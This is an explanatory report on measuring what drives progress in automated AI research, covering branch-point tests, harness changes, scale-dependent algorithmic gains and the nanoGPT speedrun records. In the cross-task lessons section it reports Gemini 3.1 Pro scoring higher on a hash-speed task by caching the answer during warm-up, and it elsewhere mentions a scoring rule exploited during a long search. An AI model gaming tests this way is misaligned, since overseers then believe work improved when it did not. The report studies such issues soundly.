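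A language model can sometimes anticipate an interaction. A simple statistical method predicted that a variant of the Muon optimiser would improve nanochat by 0.018 bits per byte, because similar changes had helped other systems. The variant instead made nanochat, which already used Muon, worse by 0.036. Even without records, the language model predicted that the variant would make it worse by 0.035.

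An overseer could use such predictions to decide which ablations to run first. However, Wang and colleagues tested predictions about the effects of modifying a fixed starting system, not of removing a change from a finished one. The predictions are also least useful for interactions that the model fails to predict and the overseer doesn't suspect. Some of the budget should therefore go to a screen, which includes every change whether or not anyone expects it to matter.

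## Changes that improve the research process and not the model

An ablation of a finished model can measure the effects of only the edits that the model contains, but an agent may make a discovery because of something outside the model, such as an instruction or a tool. In *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, an automated search added a rule to an agent's harness. After every five commits, the agent was prompted to check whether progress had stalled and, if so, to try a larger structural change. On one task, the agent had been refining a Python program. After one of these prompts, it switched to C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1.

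An overseer who reverted the edits in the final program would find that the move to C helped a lot. The rule would get no credit, because it isn't part of the program. It is unclear whether the rule deserves any, since the agent might have moved to C without it.

Notes from earlier trials, access to published papers, or a stronger model to do the research can leave just as little trace in the final model. Some systems make such changes automatically. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) presents AIDE², in which an outer loop rewrites the research agent to make its research more efficient. Removing a change to the research process after the run cannot alter the final score, so the overseer has to find out what the search would have discovered without it.

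### Returning to a branch point

A *branch point* is a saved moment in a research run from which the search can continue in more than one way. The test has four steps:

1. Restore everything the agent had just before the change: code, checkpoints, notes, conversation and remaining budget.
2. Start several continuations with the change and several without it, and keep the model, evaluation and all other settings the same.
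3. Give every continuation the same budget.
4. Score the best version from each one on reserved data, then compare the averages and the spread of the two groups.

As with any result picked out for its high score, the original run should not count as one of the continuations with the change.

The position of the branch point determines what the test measures. Suppose an agent starts a file of notes at trial 100 and makes a breakthrough at trial 300. Deleting the notes at trial 300 leaves the agent with all the code the notes helped it write, so the test measures only how useful they are from then on. Measuring their whole contribution requires going back to trial 100 and rerunning the agent without them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, draw the same distinction for explanations of why agents fail. They argue that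 reading a finished transcript cannot separate a cause of failure from something that happened alongside it.

Restoring the state exactly is also difficult, because a snapshot can omit something that affects later steps. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then continued from each with a fixed rule in place of a language model. Restored copies of the same state always matched each other, but they diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. They diverged because the snapshots didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved and restored that too, every copy matched the live run.

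An overseer who compared restored copies only with each other, or who looked only at final grades, which never differed, would have missed the error. Repeated branches don't need identical random numbers, but comparing a restored copy with the live run can also reveal a missing file or setting that does matter. Each branch also needs its own label in the log. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that without one, a record can look consistent while mixing events from incompatible runs.

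Starting branches from the same point doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) calls this kind of test a "counterfactual fork" and notes that researchers must still repeat it and look for other differences between the branches.

### Different recipes of equal quality

Two branches may end with the same score but very different models. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports three runs of an agent team on nanochat, which reached 0.9777, 0.9795 and 0.9780 bits per byte after 62 to 75 experiments each. In the first run the agents explored an optimiser setting and shorter attention windows, in the second they explored learning rates, and in the third they halved the batch size and rescaled the model's encoding of word positions. An ablation of the third model might well show that it needs the smaller batch, but the other two runs did about as well with different changes.

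A branch test should therefore compare scores, not whether both branches found the same edits. Comparing progress over the whole run also helps. The second *AutoScientists* run ended slightly behind the first because it stopped before trying one schedule that the first run had reached at experiment 54. A process change that only makes discoveries happen sooner can appear to give a large benefit after 50 experiments and none after 500.

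Search can also get stuck. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) describes eight runs with the same model and starting state that levelled off at substantially different scores. Each run mostly kept refining one family of solutions, which the paper calls an "idea basin". This is *path dependence*, where early choices limit what the agent finds later. If an overseer compares one branch with the change and one without it, the difference in their scores may only reflect which basin each branch happened to enter.

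The earlier formula gives the number of branches needed, with σ now the standard deviation between whole searches. Among the three nanochat runs, σ was 0.001 bits per byte, so detecting an improvement of that size would take about 16 branches of each kind. Three runs give only a rough estimate of σ, which also varies with the type of work. When *Automating ML for Science* (2026) repeated an agent's runs on six scientific benchmarks, gains from better engineering were similar each time, while gains that depended on an insight varied more. Testing a tool meant to inspire new ideas therefore takes more repeats than testing one that prevents crashes.

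Branch tests therefore take a lot of machine time. Even with autoresearch's five-minute trials, comparing two ways of doing research takes 11 days on one machine if each gets 16 branches of 100 trials.

Shorter branches are cheaper but can end before a harness change shows its benefit. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) lists every change to its harness beside the failure that prompted it. Most of these failures would not have appeared in a two-day run, including storage that broke under heavy use and a scoring rule that was exploited during a long search. Replaying recorded results also saves money, and *DiscoveryRSI* (2026) uses it to screen harness changes. But if the changed agent would try an experiment that isn't in the log, someone has to run it.

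### Testing whether experience helps

Li and colleagues used branch points to measure what agents gain from their own experience. They gave seven models 36 tasks, such as speeding up a sorting program or fine-tuning a small model. They split a run in two near its middle. One branch continued normally. In the other, they restarted the agent and erased its conversation, its notes and the comments in its code, but kept the current solution. They compared the next commit from each branch, because the restarted agent might rebuild its lost experience if given more time.

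Across 32 tasks, experience raised the average score of the next commit for six of the seven models. LongCat-2.0 gained the most, at 0.145, while Claude Opus 4.7, which had the best overall results, gained only 0.036. Experience helped Kimi K2.7 Code on 17 tasks and hurt it on 10, but its average fell by 0.013 because a few unfinished commits scored zero.

Individual cases show that memory of earlier attempts can help or hurt. GPT-5.5 had found one sorting method slow and switched to a better one, but without its memory it went straight back to the slow method. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had tried a strong algorithm once, measured it as slow and dropped it. The branch with memory kept avoiding that algorithm, while the branch without memory tried it again, implemented it correctly and overtook the other branch.

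The comparison provides good evidence that experience usually improves an agent's next step. It stops after one commit, so we don't know how much experience improves the result at the end of a run. Each task contributed only one pair of commits per model, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single task. Newer models may depend on their notes more or less than these models do.

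The team also tested whether lessons from one task help on another. Each model wrote a page of lessons from a solved task and then made three fresh attempts at each of 19 others. DeepSeek's average score rose by 0.093, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 0.017. On one task, which was to compute a cryptographic hash faster, Gemini's lessons raised its best score by 0.62. Gemini had learned from its earlier work to store the answer during the warm-up and return it during the timed test, so the score rose even though the program did not compute hashes any faster.

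### Organon and its revisions of itself

Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Organon*, describe an agent that searches for better programs and rewrites its own methods along the way. It can change how it picks programs to build on, what it remembers, which diagnostic tools it has and how it directs its worker agents. The programs found so far and their history stay in place when it does so. The records contain every revision with the diagnosis behind it, so an overseer can follow a revision through five stages:

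1. The agent diagnoses a problem or proposes a revision.
2. It defines a new component.
3. It activates the component.
4. The search actually uses it.
5. Consequences appear.

Ahmed and colleagues count only revisions that reached the fourth stage, and some did not. In one run, the agent noticed that a new exploration routine was unreachable and replaced it before activation. *HarnessTTT* (2026), which studies another agent with an adjustable harness, shows why it matters whether a change is used. The agent had access to a new tool, but a later gain coincided with new starting points and retuned parameters, and there was no record that the tool had contributed.

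Organon ran once on each of 21 tasks, with up to 100 attempts per task, and activated a median of 11 revisions. On 14 tasks, at least 70% of the total improvement came after the first revision. But the first revision typically came after only four attempts, so most of the improvement would probably have come after it even if the revisions had done nothing. On seven tasks, nothing had improved before the first revision, but the agent had made only two to eight attempts by then.

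Some individual cases are more suggestive. In a task about packing circles into a square, the agent made almost no progress for 17 attempts. The score rose after it began giving its workers the best arrangement as verified data. Ahmed and colleagues still decline to estimate the effect of any single revision, because revisions accumulate and interact within each run. Progress after a revision therefore does not establish that the revision caused it. They call for repeated runs and controlled ablations.

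They are right to refuse, because with 11 revisions in a row, the later ones respond to results that the earlier ones helped produce. If the second revision had been different, the agent might never have proposed the third. Organon's design would make branch tests fairly easy, because it can withdraw a component during a run. But withdrawal alone is not enough, since the programs that the component helped find would remain. A simpler first test would compare complete runs with self-revision on and off. It would measure the joint effect of all the revisions without dividing it among them.

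### Literature access and permission to edit code

In the first phase of Safdar and Saadeldin's ten-week study of an agent designing an image classifier, only 2 of the agent's 42 proposals changed the model's code, and the rest adjusted settings. The researchers then gave the agent access to published papers and code. In the next phase, 16 of 21 proposals changed the code, and they cited at least 24 different papers.

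When Safdar and Saadeldin introduced the papers, they also changed the agent's instructions to permit code changes and to require a basis in the literature for each proposal. Permission to edit code could by itself explain much of the rise in code edits, so the papers may not be the main cause. Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge this confound and add that they did only one run.

Their paper is also inconsistent about what changed. Its overview lists code editing among the agent's tools from the start, and the agent made two code changes in the first phase. If the agent was always allowed to edit code, the new permission mattered less, although explicitly inviting it to do so may still have had a large effect. The overview also lists 25 proposals for the second phase instead of 21, but 16 out of 25 would still be a large increase.

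A third explanation is that the agent had run out of useful settings to adjust. Only 6 of the last 29 proposals in the first phase helped. But the agent kept adjusting settings through all 29 and showed little sign of turning to code on its own.

The benefit to the model is less clear than the change in behaviour. The share of successful proposals barely moved, from 36% to 38%. Excluding one huge early gain, the average gain per success fell from 0.29 to 0.19 percentage points. However, gains get harder as accuracy approaches 100%, and the best model still improved from 95.1% to 96.6%. Safdar and Saadeldin believe the run would almost certainly have stayed at its earlier level without the transition. That is plausible, but they did not continue the search without it.

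### Weights and harness improved in turn

The problem is worse when training also changes the model that acts as the agent. In *VACE*, Qi, He and colleagues (2026) alternate between improving an agent's weights and improving its harness. In each round they train the model with the current harness, use its mistakes to propose a revised harness, and test both harnesses with the newly trained model. They keep the revision only if it scores higher.

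Of 44 proposed revisions, 25 raised the score, 17 lowered it and 2 left it unchanged. If none of the revisions had any real effect, chance alone would still produce a split at least this uneven more than a quarter of the time. The test is also coarse, because a few answers can move the score by several points. On OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about documents, the first accepted revision gained 3.8 points by getting two more answers right out of 53.

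Each decision to accept or reject a revision also applies only to the model's weights at that time. For example, an instruction to answer after a single search might help a weak model but hold back a better-trained one. An accepted revision might therefore hurt performance a few rounds later.

The study's final scores, in per cent, allow a comparison of separate and joint improvement:

| What changed | OfficeQA | AutomationBench |
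|---|---|---|
| Neither | 32.11 | 50.26 |
| Harness only | 35.28 | 61.62 |
| Weights only | 38.83 | 66.10 |
| Both in turn | 45.26 | 75.19 |
| Interaction | +3.26 | −2.27 |

The interaction is positive on one benchmark and negative on the other, and neither figure is convincing. On OfficeQA, 3.26 points equals fewer than four of the 109 test questions, and Qi and colleagues trained only one agent per method. The rows also don't combine the same parts, because the harness developed alongside the training is different from the one developed for the untrained model.

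Qi and colleagues suggest testing different checkpoints with different versions of the harness, but they have not done so. Testing the original and final weights with both the original and final harness would give four scores, enough to calculate the interaction between the final weights and the final harness. Part of the harness's contribution would still be counted as the weights', because the model learned from work it did with the revised harness. Measuring that part requires a separate training run with the original harness, like the one in the "weights only" row. The joint method beat that run by 6.4 points on OfficeQA and 9.1 on AutomationBench. These differences are the best available estimates of the total gain from revising the harness.

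### Factorial tests of agent settings

If researchers can choose the settings freely, they can design an experiment that separates the settings' effects. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build models of how people play a word game. They varied six factors: the agent, the task, the metric the agent had to optimise, the agent's reasoning effort, the amount of training data, and which part of the data they held back for scoring. They ran each of the 144 combinations once and discarded four runs that produced invalid simulations.

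Each level of reasoning effort appears equally often with every combination of the other settings, so differences in settings such as dataset size don't confound comparisons between levels. From the lowest effort to the highest, the median number of tokens roughly tripled for Claude Code and rose about 2.5-fold for Codex, and both agents wrote longer programs. Neither agent clearly improved on the metric it was told to optimise, though small gains may have gone undetected because each combination of task and metric had at most 36 runs.

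The experiment cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, because one agent was Codex with GPT-5.5 and the other was Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. For Codex, the wording of some prompts also varied with the amount of data. He and colleagues ran each combination only once because of the expense. The most expensive run took more than 70 minutes and $33.

Li and colleagues separated the effect of the model from that of the harness by running three models in Claude Code, in OpenCode, and in each model's own harness. The ranking of the models stayed the same. Best-of-three scores differed by at most 0.035 between harnesses, but Kimi's average was 0.055 higher in its own harness than in Claude Code. An overseer who compared only the best runs would have missed most of that benefit.

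A factorial design can also start from a branch point. For the image-classifier study, researchers would return to the end of the first phase and test every combination of three changes: access to papers, permission to edit code, and the requirement to cite earlier work. Running two branches for each of the eight combinations would give 16 branches, eight with each change and eight without it. If each branch tested 21 proposals at 2.5 hours each, the median for that study, the training would take 840 hours, or five weeks if the branches ran one after another.

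## Whether small-scale attributions hold at larger scale

Karpathy's agent found its 20 improvements on a 12-layer model, and together they still helped a 24-layer one. That doesn't show that each change contributed the same share of the gain at both sizes, or that any of them would help a model trained with a million times more compute. Agents experiment on small models because the trials take little compute, so most of the gains in a research log were measured at small scale. Safdar and Saadeldin describe carrying small-scale decisions over to larger models as a typical problem in long automated runs. When they enlarged their agent's model, they also had to prompt the agent to retune its training recipe.

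### Gains as a function of compute

The *compute-equivalent gain* of a change is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If a model needs 10¹⁸ FLOPs (arithmetic operations) of training to reach that level without the change and half as many with it, the gain is 2×.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain as a function of compute, f(C), where the old recipe with compute C performs as well as the new recipe with compute C/f(C). A single multiplier is the value of f at one scale, and it holds at other scales only if f is constant. A change is *scale-dependent* if f varies with C.

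Scaling laws show how such a function arises. A language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, tends to fall with compute C as

L = E + a × C^(−α)

Here E is the *irreducible loss*, which no model can avoid because text is partly unpredictable, and α is the *scaling exponent*. If two recipes have the same exponent, the better one saves the same factor of compute at every scale. If the new recipe has a larger exponent α′, that factor grows in proportion to C^(α′/α − 1), where C is the compute spent on the new recipe.

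An overseer who assumes that algorithms multiply capability by the same factor at every scale can see progress where there was none. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme case. The conventional model sets capability equal to A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so it calculates A as capability divided by T. Suppose that capability really equals min(A, T) × T, so that good algorithms help only when there is enough compute to exploit them. If compute rises from 10 to 100 while A stays at 100, the conventional calculation shows A rising from 10 to 100, even though the algorithms haven't changed.

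### The earlier estimate from published models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated algorithmic progress from the published results of about 230 models released between 2012 and 2023. It fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token of data becomes more effective at a constant yearly rate. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the gain from 2014 to 2023 was about 22,000×. Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period.

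Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide the improvement between pairs of models. They credited 60–95% of the fall in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, to larger models and datasets, and 5–40% to algorithms. For example, the share credited to algorithms was 19% between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, but only 7% between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-3. On a logarithmic scale of compute, the same study's 22,000× and million-fold figures give algorithms a share of about 42%. The two sets of estimates differ mainly because they use different scales and compare different models.

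Neither division accounts for changes whose value depends on scale. If a new architecture helps little with a small compute budget but a lot with a large one, much of the gain is an interaction between the architecture and the compute. Ho and colleagues warn that some innovations may become obsolete at larger scales, while others barely help small models. They also note that they never directly observed a 22,000× gain. A later estimate, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), lacked the data to test for scale dependence.

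### Ablations on a small Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000× gain by experiment. They compared an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence and carries a memory forward, with two kinds of Transformer, which rely on attention instead. The "Modern Transformer" had components that are now standard, and the "Retro Transformer" had four of them reverted to approximate the 2017 design.

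For the ablations, they used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and changed one component at a time. They tried three learning rates for each version, and more if the best one differed from the default. They then measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all versions reached. The second column of the table gives the measured gains.

| Change | Gain measured alone | Gain after rescaling |
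|---|---|---|
| Newer activation function (SwiGLU for GeLU) | 1.17× | 1.04× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | 1.44× | 1.09× |
| Normalising before each block, not after | 1.87× | 1.15× |
| Simpler normalisation (RMSNorm) | 1.09× | 1.02× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× | about 1.01× |
| All together | 3.55× predicted | 1.33× |

The two normalisation rows count as one of the four reverted components. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the Modern Transformer is 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro Transformer, but the measured gain was 1.33×. For all the changes since the LSTM, the predicted gain was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×. Both predictions are too high by a factor of about 2.7, but the second comparison only weakly confirms the first because it includes the same four changes.

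Gundlach and colleagues explain this with an analogy. A Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Testing each old part in a modern car would therefore exaggerate how much each new part had contributed. The analogy describes a synergy, although their term for the pattern, "sub-multiplicative", could suggest that the changes are redundant. Synergies make leave-one-out gains combine to more than the total gain. If only pairs of changes interact, adding each one alone to the Retro Transformer would give a combined prediction of about 0.5×. The changes would on balance do harm until they were made together, a prediction that would take little compute to test.

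The headline figures make the size of the interaction look much more certain than it is. The combined gains come from curves fitted across many model sizes, but the separate gains come from a model of one size. According to a footnote, individual training curves give gains of 2.7× for the four changes and 5.9× for everything since the LSTM. That leaves a shortfall of only a factor of 1.3 for the four changes. Measuring the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer in the same way would lower the overall prediction from 21.7× to about 8×, not far above the measured 5.9×. There is probably some synergy, but much of the apparent gap may come from mixing two methods.

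To divide the smaller total among the changes, Gundlach and colleagues shrink all the separate gains by the same proportion on a logarithmic scale. The table's third column applies this rule to the four changes by raising each gain to the power 0.225. The gains then multiply to the right total, but this is only one way to divide the credit. If rotary encoding interacted with nothing, its measured gain of 1.44× would be correct, yet the rule would still cut it to 1.09×. Finding the interactions would require testing all 16 combinations of the four components.

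### Extrapolating to 2023

For the scaling experiments, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the Modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Given the difference between 0.093 and 0.067, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. The measured advantage was 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 and 29× at a loss of 4.4, and it extrapolates to about 77× at 2017 compute levels.

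The second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between model size and data. OpenAI's "Kaplan" scaling rule of 2020 put most additional compute into larger models, while DeepMind's "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 increased model size and data equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of switching to the Chinchilla rule, using a formula that assumes the Chinchilla law is correct. The benefit is 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOPs, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² and more than 40× at 10²⁵. An ablation on a small model could not have found the larger gains. However, it is unclear how many developers followed the Kaplan rule.

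At 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the level they assign to 2023, the estimated gains are:

- 352× for replacing the LSTM with a Transformer scaled by the Kaplan rule;
- 3.7× for switching to the Chinchilla rule;
- 2.6× for everything else, including 2× for *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of the network for each token.

Together these come to about 3,360×, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the logarithm of the total. Gundlach and colleagues also found estimates of up to 3× for better data and 1.68× for better tokenisers, which split text into tokens, but left them out as too uncertain. Including both would raise the total to about 17,000×, close to the earlier estimate, and reduce the scale-dependent share to 74%.

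The total is very sensitive to the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM's and Transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. They kept the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOPs and changed only the slope from there. If the coefficients of the power laws stay fixed instead, the range is 17× to 2.16 million×. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain under either method. The paper's abstract for the ICML 2026 conference gave a total of 6,930×, about twice the latest figure, but nearly the same scale-dependent share. The conclusion that a few changes account for most of the gain is therefore better supported than any particular total.

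The small difference between the two Transformers' exponents may also matter. Gundlach and colleagues treat 0.093 and 0.089 as practically equal, but if the difference is real, a millionfold increase in compute would nearly double the combined value of the four newer components.

### Progress relative to what

Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, each time with 4.1 times as much compute but no new ideas. If such models are always twice as efficient as *dense* Transformers, which use the whole network for every token, the measured gains would develop as follows, with the first year's gain over the LSTM set to 100×:

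| Year | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100× | 2× |
| 1 | 163× | 2× |
| 2 | 266× | 2× |
| 3 | 433× | 2× |
| Yearly growth | 63% | 0% |

The starting value is invented, but the growth rates come from Gundlach and colleagues. Both columns are correct. The LSTM would fall further behind each year because it uses additional compute less effectively, even though the developer's algorithms would stay the same. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes this as gaining ever more advantage from a single switch made years earlier. An overseer who reports a rate of algorithmic progress therefore needs to name the baseline. For judging an agent's recent work, the sensible baseline is the system the agent started from.

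The 0% depends on assuming that the benefit of mixture-of-experts models stays at 2×. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one paper that found a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOPs and another that found 20× at 10²⁰, with the gain growing with compute in both. The two estimates differ too much to establish the size of the effect, but they suggest that progress relative to dense Transformers was above zero. They also show that researchers can treat a change as scale-independent in an attribution merely because nobody tested it at several scales.

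### When scale dependence comes from tuning

A change can appear to lose or gain value with scale because researchers tuned one version better than the other. Two studies of optimisers illustrate this. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared ten optimisers and found that the fastest, including Muon, were 1.4 times as efficient as the standard AdamW on models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as efficient on models with 1.2 billion. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) worked out rules for changing the learning rate and weight decay with model size. With these rules, Muon and two related optimisers kept an advantage of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With incorrect rules, the advantage quickly disappeared.

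Small errors in loss cause large errors in estimated compute. Qiu and colleagues note that when the scaling exponent is 0.05, a 2% change in loss changes the compute estimate by about 40%.

The LSTM is the obvious candidate for such an error. Gundlach and colleagues tuned its learning rate across model sizes, as they did for the Transformers, and chose one layer because two performed worse. But they kept most other settings fixed and found little research on how to scale LSTMs. If poor tuning raised the LSTM's reducible loss by a further 6% with each tenfold increase in compute, that alone would explain the gap between the exponents of 0.067 and 0.093. The confidence intervals on the exponents, at most ±0.001, reflect only how well the curves fit, not the possibility of poor tuning. The Transformer's exponent is more trustworthy because it agrees with an independent study, and earlier work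 on speech models also found that Transformers scale better than LSTMs. So the Transformer probably does scale better, but the size of its advantage could be well off.

The models are also tiny. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho describes the first version's projection as "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude, and the latest version still projects about that far. A change's scale-dependence may itself vary with scale, so a trend that is straight across small models could bend at larger scales. The experiments also used passages of only 128 tokens, which may understate the Transformer's advantage because attention is most useful in long texts.

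### Selection bias in historical data

Historical data has the opposite weakness. It includes large models, but nobody assigned compute to them at random. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, notes that developers choose how much to spend after seeing how good their algorithms are. If those with better algorithms also use more training data, a statistical model will attribute some of the algorithmic gains to the data. If they use less because they can win without it, the model will overstate algorithmic progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true improvement of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% when the correlation between the amount of training data and algorithm quality was +0.5, and at 93% when it was −0.5.

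The sign of the correlation is unknown. Whitfill compares two exponents for the effect of more data, 0.37 from controlled experiments and 0.04 from Ho and colleagues' analysis of historical models. Taken at face value, the comparison suggests that Ho and colleagues' estimated rate of algorithmic progress is about nine times too high. Whitfill stresses that the studies may differ for many other reasons, and the correction looks too large because applying it to the whole estimate would reduce 22,000× to about 3×, less than Gundlach and colleagues measured even on their tiny models. Experiments avoid this bias because the researchers set the compute themselves, which is a good reason to prefer ablations whenever the overseer can run them.

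### How much of the progress is data

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same dataset, and Ho and colleagues could not separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested both effects directly. They combined seven training recipes published between 2019 and 2025, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with seven public datasets from the same years. They trained models at budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, better data gave a 12.0× gain and better recipes gave a 3.7× gain.

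Patel and Han conclude that recipe and dataset improvements are mostly independent. Their effects on benchmark scores are almost additive, with a fixed effect for each recipe plus one for each dataset explaining 88% of the variation. Measured in compute saved, however, the improvements overlap heavily. The joint gain was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, while the separate gains multiply to about 44×.

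Because the gains overlap, data's share depends on the order in which credit is assigned. Suppose Patel and Han measured each separate gain with the other ingredient at its 2019 version. Data then accounts for 12× of the 15× gain, or 92% on a logarithmic scale, if it gets credit first, but only about 4×, or 52%, if recipes get credit first. Its Shapley value is the average of these two shares, 72%. Data gets the larger share in either order, although its lead could be small.

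This is good evidence for small models and public datasets, but it may not extend to frontier models. Patel and Han themselves expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) supports this, finding that with enough compute it is best not to filter, and that large models benefit even from documents whose words are in random order. A filter could therefore account for most of a small model's improvement but harm a large model. The benefit of larger text collections may instead grow with scale, since a small model trained briefly has no use for most of the extra text.

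Patel and Han's result also depends on their choice of metric. Their benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in English, which favour clean prose over code or legal documents. Many advances in model design also make large training runs stable or affordable, a benefit that tests on small models capture poorly. Patel and Han's result is therefore compatible with the Transformer's large share in the other study, which covers a longer period, starts from an older architecture and measures loss on fixed data. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho concludes that both data and scale-dependent changes are important, but doubts that either explanation fully accounts for the numbers. Ho adds that capabilities kept improving over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data.

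### Ablating at several scales

An overseer who wants to apply a small-scale attribution to a larger model can test how each gain changes with compute:

1. Choose at least three compute budgets, each ten times the last. The two smaller ones add only 11% to the cost of the largest.
2. At each budget, train the full system and the system without the change. Give both the same amount of retuning, then run the chosen settings again with fresh seeds.
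3. Convert the difference in loss into a compute-equivalent gain, using the scaling curve of the system without the change.
4. Plot the logarithm of the gain against the logarithm of compute and fit a straight line.
5. Report the gains at the tested budgets, the slope, and a range for the target budget.

Suppose a change gives a compute gain of 1.2× at 10¹⁷ FLOPs, 1.3× at 10¹⁸ and 1.4× at 10¹⁹, each with a standard error of 5%. A line fitted to these results predicts a gain of 1.77× at 10²² FLOPs, with a 95% range from 1.33× to 2.34×. Testing only the smallest model would have given 1.2×, which is below that range. The loss measurements have to be very precise, because with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 5% error in compute corresponds to an error of only 0.25% in loss.

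Interactions can also vary with scale, so it is worth removing important groups of changes together at each budget too. With two changes, this means training all four combinations at two or more budgets. If their synergy grows with compute, the credit each change receives at small scale will not reliably predict its value in the larger model.

The 95% range covers measurement noise but not the chance that the trend stops being linear. If the compute budget allows one run at 10²⁰ FLOPs, the overseer can leave that run out of the fit and check whether the line predicts its result. If it doesn't, the overseer should widen the range or report only the gains at the scales tested.

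## A worked reconstruction from the nanoGPT speedrun record

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Its records form one of the few long research logs that anyone can download and rerun. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), entrants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a Transformer, originally with 124 million parameters, until its loss on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28. They may change the architecture, the optimiser and the code, but not the data. Each record builds on the one before. METR counts 77 records from 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speed-up of about 31×.

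### Checking the record times

The official times are calculated from a chain of measured differences rather than measured directly. In a recent record described by METR (2026), the entrant ran the old code in 86.74 seconds and the new code in 86.22. The maintainer checked the difference of 0.52 seconds and subtracted it from the old official time of 86.10 to get 85.58. Comparing both versions on one machine keeps hardware differences out of each step, but small errors can add up over dozens of records. Such errors are not a concern for the first 21 records, because Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) reran them on their own machines for *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* and got almost the same times. Rerunning records 21 and 77 side by side would check the rest.

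The timing rules also changed after record 21, when Jordan banned a compiler setting and began timing some steps that had not been timed before. These changes added almost four seconds to the same code's time. Subtracting neighbouring rows of the leaderboard makes record 22 look 3.4 seconds slower than record 21, although it was 1.4 seconds faster than the re-timed version.

Entrants normally have to show, at the 1% significance level, that their average loss is no higher than 3.28. Records 22 to 25 were exempt because they changed only how efficiently the code ran. A contestant later found that at least two of them, and probably all four, had an average loss of 3.281. Jordan thinks the most likely cause is that he changed some constants in the model's output layer while re-timing record 21. The leaderboard listed the update only as a re-timing. If he is right, an overseer who reverted the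 four records one by one would not find the cause.

The significance test applies to the loss, not the time saved, so an entry can get credit for time saved by its predecessor's work. If one record finishes at a loss of 3.277, the next can be faster simply by shortening the training until the loss is back at 3.28. Ablations therefore have to compare versions at equal loss.

### METR's classification of the records

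With help from Claude Code, METR classified each record by where its main idea came from. Ideas taken directly from a paper or library ("imported") sped up training by 6.7×, ideas adapted from existing work by 3.0×, and ideas invented in the speedrun by 1.6×. Multiplied together, these factors roughly equal the total speed-up. On a logarithmic scale, imported ideas account for about 55% of the speed-up and invented ones for about 14%.

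METR also rated how obvious each idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas together contributed about 21×. For example, record 12 was mostly a move to a newly released attention library, and it cut training time by 30%. Over time, the focus shifted from the model's architecture to attention and splitting work between chips, and later towards optimisers and low-level GPU code.

Four records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rates none of them as deep, but notes that they look much like other recent records, so four cases can't show that agents have shallower ideas than people. The log also doesn't include the agents' failed attempts, their computing costs or the amount of human direction. One of the agents, Station, discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for the attention window. People had missed this for months, and any edit to the setting during that time would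 have had no effect.

Multiplying the gains of successive records credits changes in log order, so it assigns each interaction to the later change. The table shows how much this affects METR's main conclusions.

| Conclusion | Does it depend on log order? |
|---|---|
| Training became about 31× faster | No |
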